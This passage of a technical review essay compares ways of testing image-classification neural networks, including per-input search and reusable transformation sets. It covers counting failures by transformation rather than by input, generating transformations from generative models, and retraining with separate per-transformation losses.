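Coverage saves little computation in any case, because measuring it means running the network on the changed images, and that run already shows whether the answers changed. Coverage could still help steer a search towards failures it would otherwise miss, but few researchers have checked. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 29 studies report how much coverage their generated inputs achieved, and eight examine what coverage guidance contributed to the search. Guo and colleagues describe that contribution as "insufficiently explored".

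### A few critical images or many ordinary ones

Per-input search is the better choice for a small number of important images. Searching 20 images takes 40 minutes at DLFuzz's measured speed, while learning a set of transformations takes 5 hours. The search can also adapt to each image, and several failures from one critical image may help a developer see what the network gets wrong.

A reusable set is better when new images keep arriving and the network stays the same. If 1,000 new images arrive every day, DLFuzz needs 33 hours to process each day's images, so it falls further behind each day, while a learned set takes seconds. A generator as fast as DeepFault would take about 16 minutes, so speed is not a strong reason to learn a set when such a generator is available. The remaining reason is that a person can read and judge five transformations.

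A tester can also combine the two approaches by applying the set of transformations to every image, then running a per-input search on the critical images for which no transformation caused a failure.

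## Should failures be counted by input or by transformation?

The comparison of HOMRS with DLFuzz counted failing inputs, or the source images behind them. Yuan, Wang and Su (2024) argue in *See the Forest, not Trees* that testers should count the transformations that cause failures. If rotation changes a network's answer on 300 images and a brightness change does so on two, they count two errors, not 302.

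### One weakness, countless inputs

Their argument starts from the decision boundary, the border in the space of all images between those the network puts in one class and those it puts in another. Where the boundary is in the wrong place, the network misclassifies a region of images, and even a tiny region contains countless images. Suppose a network misreads a particular image of a 7 whenever it is rotated by between 8.0 and 8.5 degrees. A tester who tries every tenth of a degree finds six failures and one who tries every thousandth finds 501, but both have found the same weakness.

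A network can have many such regions, and they may not be connected. A search for as many failing inputs as possible can stay in one region and never reach the others.

Yuan and colleagues define a transformation as a change that affects one property of an input, such as its angle or brightness, in the same way on every input. Each property can have only one transformation. If the transformation changes the network's answer on at least one input, they call the property an erroneous property and count it once, regardless of how strong the change is or how many images fail. This definition excludes pixel patterns computed for a single image, so it can't be used to determine whether DLFuzz or HOMRS finds more errors.

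### Transformations from a generative model

Earlier studies usually used fewer than ten transformations, too few to show whether a search overlooks many of them. Yuan and colleagues obtained almost 2,000 per dataset from the latent spaces of generative models. If a model G turns a latent vector z into an image, a small step ε in the latent space changes the image by approximately

G(z + ε) − G(z) ≈ J(z) ε.

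Here J(z) is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each pixel value and a column for each number in z. Each entry gives how fast that pixel value changes as that latent number changes. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits the Jacobian into directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another. Each direction gives a transformation of the image x = G(z):

tᵢ(x) = G(z + vᵢ).

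The length of vᵢ sets the strength. On a portrait, one direction may turn the head and another may make the person look older.

Most of these directions change the whole image. To change only one part, such as the mouth, the program finds a direction v that changes the mouth and keeps only the component that leaves the rest of the image alone:

x′ = G(z + BBᵀv),

where the columns of B are directions that do not affect the rest. The program also finds the parts automatically. It averages each pixel's row of the Jacobian, groups neighbouring pixels with similar averages and merges the groups in stages. On a portrait, this picks out the eyes, nose and mouth, then the face and finally the whole image.

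Repeating the procedure on different images produces near-duplicate transformations. The program compares their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. It removes a transformation whose similarity to any other is above 0.5. As described, this rule keeps opposites, so turning a head left and turning it right could count as two errors, although both concern the angle of the head.

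The final collection for each network had 1,944 of these transformations and 44 from earlier work: nine basic image changes such as rotation and blur, four kinds of weather and 31 artistic styles. All 1,988 could make the network fail. For ImageNet photographs, Yuan and colleagues generated the transformations separately for each class, because a change to a wheel can't be applied to an animal. A tester can therefore reuse these generated transformations only within a class, whereas a rotation applies to any image.

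### Do people see distinct changes?

Yuan and colleagues ran a human study to check whether each transformation makes the same change on different images and whether different transformations make different changes. They paired 750 transformations with themselves and formed another 750 pairs of different transformations. For each pair, they asked whether the two changes were equivalent, once on the same image and once on different images. Eighteen doctoral students with experience in testing neural networks answered 500 questions each, which gave three answers per question. By majority vote, the students judged 94% of the identical pairs to be the same change and 95% of the different pairs to be different changes.

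The study's 95% figure does not establish that there are nearly 2,000 distinct properties, even though some of the remaining 5% were probably mistakes by the judges. If the transformations fell into 20 equally large groups, with no visible difference within a group, two drawn at random would still come from different groups about 95% of the time.

The students also did not judge whether the correct label stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues report seeing no invalid images, but a valid image can still need a different label. One of the tested networks identifies people, and a change of apparent age or gender may turn a face into someone else's.

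### More transformations, no more failures

The main experiment used eight networks. Five classify photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, and the other three identify faces, classify animals and recognise cars. Each test started from 500 source images, used between 10 and 1,000 transformations and took 5,000 steps:

1. Pick an image, apply a randomly chosen transformation and run the network.
2. If the answer changes, record a failure.
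3. Otherwise, check whether the changed image raises a score, such as neuron coverage or the network's uncertainty. If it does, add it to the starting images, so that later steps can change it further.

In a second version, changes did not build up. The program made 10,000 changed images in advance and ran the network on 5,000 of them, chosen either at random or by a measure of diversity.

More transformations did not produce more failures in either version. In the version where changes did not build up, the number of failures was unrelated to the number of transformations, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. In the version where they did, failures became rarer as the number of transformations grew, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98 for the five ImageNet networks and between −0.12 and −0.76 for the others. Most of the drop came with the first few hundred transformations.

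The number of failures doesn't increase with the number of transformations, mostly because of arithmetic. If the transformations change the answer 40% of the time on average, 5,000 runs give about 2,000 failures, whether there are 10 transformations or 1,000. But this supports the argument against counting inputs, because a tester who reports 2,000 failures may have found ten weaknesses or a thousand.

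The drop occurs because repeated changes of one kind add up. If the program darkens an image several times, the network may eventually fail, but darkening does little to help a later rotation cause a failure. With ten transformations, the next change has a 1 in 10 chance of being the same kind as the last, but with 1,000 the chance is 1 in 1,000.

### Forcing the search to use new transformations

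Yuan and colleagues then gave the search all 1,988 transformations and recorded how many had caused a failure so far. The number grew more and more slowly, and after 10,000 steps some transformations had still not caused one, although the search kept finding new failing inputs. They explain that the search becomes trapped in regions where the network already fails. A change that leads out of such a region is unlikely to raise the score, so the search rarely keeps the result as a starting point.

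Part of the slowdown would happen even without a trap, because the program picks transformations at random and keeps repeating ones that have already caused a failure. If every attempt had a 50% chance of causing a failure, about 63% of the transformations would have caused one after 4,000 steps, and 92% after 10,000. However, the slowdown was most obvious with the two scores that produced the most failures, and repetition alone would not explain that difference.

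Their remedy is to stop using a transformation once it has caused a failure. With this change, the number of failure-causing transformations found grew steadily. In most cases, the search found all of them in under 3,976 steps, or fewer than two per transformation. It was this fast because every transformation on the list could cause a failure. An ordinary list would also include harmless transformations, which the search would keep retrying, so a tester would need to limit the attempts on each.

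### Retraining on the failures

Developers often retrain a network on its failing inputs, labelled with the correct answers. Retraining adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Yuan and colleagues found that when the loss fell for one transformation, it rose for about half of the others. They conclude that many transformations conflict, so that protecting the network against one makes it more vulnerable to another. But if the losses for the other transformations drifted at random, about half would also rise, so the figure alone is weak evidence of conflict.

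Retraining each network on all its failing inputs together lowered the average loss for all eight networks but raised the loss for about 30% of the transformations. Those transformations had produced few failing inputs, so they had little weight in the average. Based on the higher loss, the paper describes all eight networks as more fragile to these transformations. However, it also reports that a higher loss did not always mean a higher failure rate, which is the share of random applications of a transformation that change the network's answer.

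The proposed solution calculates a separate average loss for each transformation and minimises the sum. Suppose rotation produced 90 failing inputs and blur produced 10, and the average loss was 1 for both. Suppose also that an adjustment to the weights would lower the average loss for rotation to 0.5 and raise it for blur to 2.

- **One average over all inputs:** the loss falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65, so retraining favours the adjustment.
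- **Separate averages, added:** the loss rises from 1 + 1 = 2 to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so retraining avoids it.

A compromise between conflicting transformations is possible because the loss does not have to reach zero. With two classes, a network that gives the right one a probability of 60% to 80% still answers correctly.

The table shows the highest failure rate that any transformation reached on each network.

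| Network | Before retraining | One average loss | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 76.0% | 98.5% | 67.5% |
| VGG | 78.5% | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| Inception | 85.0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| MobileNet | 72.5% | 99.0% | 61.0% |
| DenseNet | 91.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| FaceNet | 88.0% | 97.0% | 75.0% |
| AlexNet | 68.0% | 85.0% | 30.0% |
| EfficientNet | 90.0% | 100% | 62.5% |

Ordinary retraining raised the highest failure rate in seven of the eight networks, and the average highest rate across all eight rose from 81.2% to 93.0%. In Inception, even the lowest rate rose, from 0% to 12.0%. Retraining with separate losses lowered the highest rate in every network, to an average of 62.3%, without reducing accuracy on ordinary test images. This is good evidence that the weighting matters. The networks were still far from robust, though, since the worst transformation changed the answer more than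 half the time in seven of them. The paper gives only the lowest and highest rates for each network, so readers can't tell how many transformations had a higher failure rate after ordinary retraining. It also doesn't test the retrained networks on transformations left out of the retraining.

### Other ways to group failures

Counting by transformation has not been widely adopted. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues lists only one study that counts erroneous properties, apparently the 2024 study. No later study appears to have repeated the 2024 experiments, but several have used other methods to avoid counting the same weakness many times.

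*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) counts each pair of correct and predicted labels as one type of fault. All 7s misread as 1s are therefore one type, and ten digits allow 10 × 9 = 90 types. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) reports both the total number of failures and the number of distinct wrong classes.

*CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) calls comparisons based on failure rates "highly misleading" because one fault can make many inputs fail. It counts clusters of similar failing inputs, using the method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

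*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts both misclassified inputs and clusters. On four datasets, it also repeats Aghababaeyan and colleagues' check, in which a network is retrained on most of one cluster. The table gives the gain in accuracy on inputs left out of the retraining, averaged over three clusters per dataset.

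| Dataset | Gain on the same cluster | Gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 67% | 21% |
| Driving images | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

Most of the improvement stayed within the cluster, which supports the view that many failures share a cause. The smaller gains elsewhere suggest that the causes overlap. The network initially misclassified every input in these clusters, so its accuracy on them could not fall, and the gains therefore do not contradict the finding that repairs can do harm.

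The experiment supports grouping failures, but it doesn't show that transformations are the right groups. Rotation might make a network read 7s as 1s for one reason and 4s as 9s for another. Blur and noise might both cause failures by hiding the same thin stroke. Yuan and colleagues suggest that erroneous properties partly reflect clusters of failing inputs, but they did not compare the properties with the clusters.

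Counting by transformation also leaves out errors on unchanged inputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) similarly objects that evaluations using only adversarial examples can miss failures on difficult ordinary inputs.

### What a set of five can miss

The HOMRS sets changed the network's answer on 78% of held-out MNIST digits, but a set of five transformations can reveal at most five erroneous properties if each chain counts as one, or six if the tester counts the basic transformations within the chains. A set can expose thousands of failing inputs and still miss most kinds of weakness. The number it misses on digits is unknown because the 2024 study used photographs, which have many more properties to change.

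Maximising the kill ratio can make this worse, because a blur that causes failures only on digits that already fail under rotation doesn't raise the ratio, although it may reveal a different weakness. The similarity goal in HOMRS may help keep the blur, but it can't add a kind of change that is missing from the list of six.

Chains also make it harder to identify the weakness. If an image fails after a rotation, a shift and a change of contrast, any of the three could be responsible. The tester can run each step alone and each pair of steps. If none of these tests fails, the weakness lies in the combination of all three.

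Retraining on the failures from a small set of transformations may also make the network weaker against other changes. A tester can check for this by leaving some transformations out of the retraining and comparing their failure rates before and after.

### Severity and frequency

Counting each transformation once treats rare and common failures alike. Before retraining, the transformations' failure rates in DenseNet ranged from 5.5% to 91.5%, yet each counted as one error. In Inception and AlexNet the lowest rate was 0%, so random trials of at least one transformation produced no failures, although it was listed because it could cause one. The 31 artistic styles also count as 31 errors and brightness as only one, even though cameras rarely produce photographs that look like paintings.

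A developer deciding what to repair first would want to know the expected cost of each weakness:

expected cost = frequency in use × failure rate × cost of one error.

Suppose 20% of scanned digits are tilted and the network misreads 10% of those, while 0.1% are badly smudged and it misreads 90% of those. In 100,000 scans, tilt causes 2,000 errors and smudges cause 90. Each counts as one erroneous property, but tilt matters more unless an error on a smudged digit does over 22 times as much harm as an error on a tilted one.

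Frequency in use matters most when the aim is to estimate a network's accuracy after deployment, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate goal from finding faults. They compared 15 ways of choosing 50 to 200 inputs for people to label. Methods that favour varied inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it, so choosing varied inputs need not make the estimate less realistic. However, they selected from existing inputs and did not choose transformations.

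With a reusable set of transformations, a tester can report the failure rate of each one separately without extra runs. Anyone who knows how often each transformation occurs in use can then work out which weakness to repair first.
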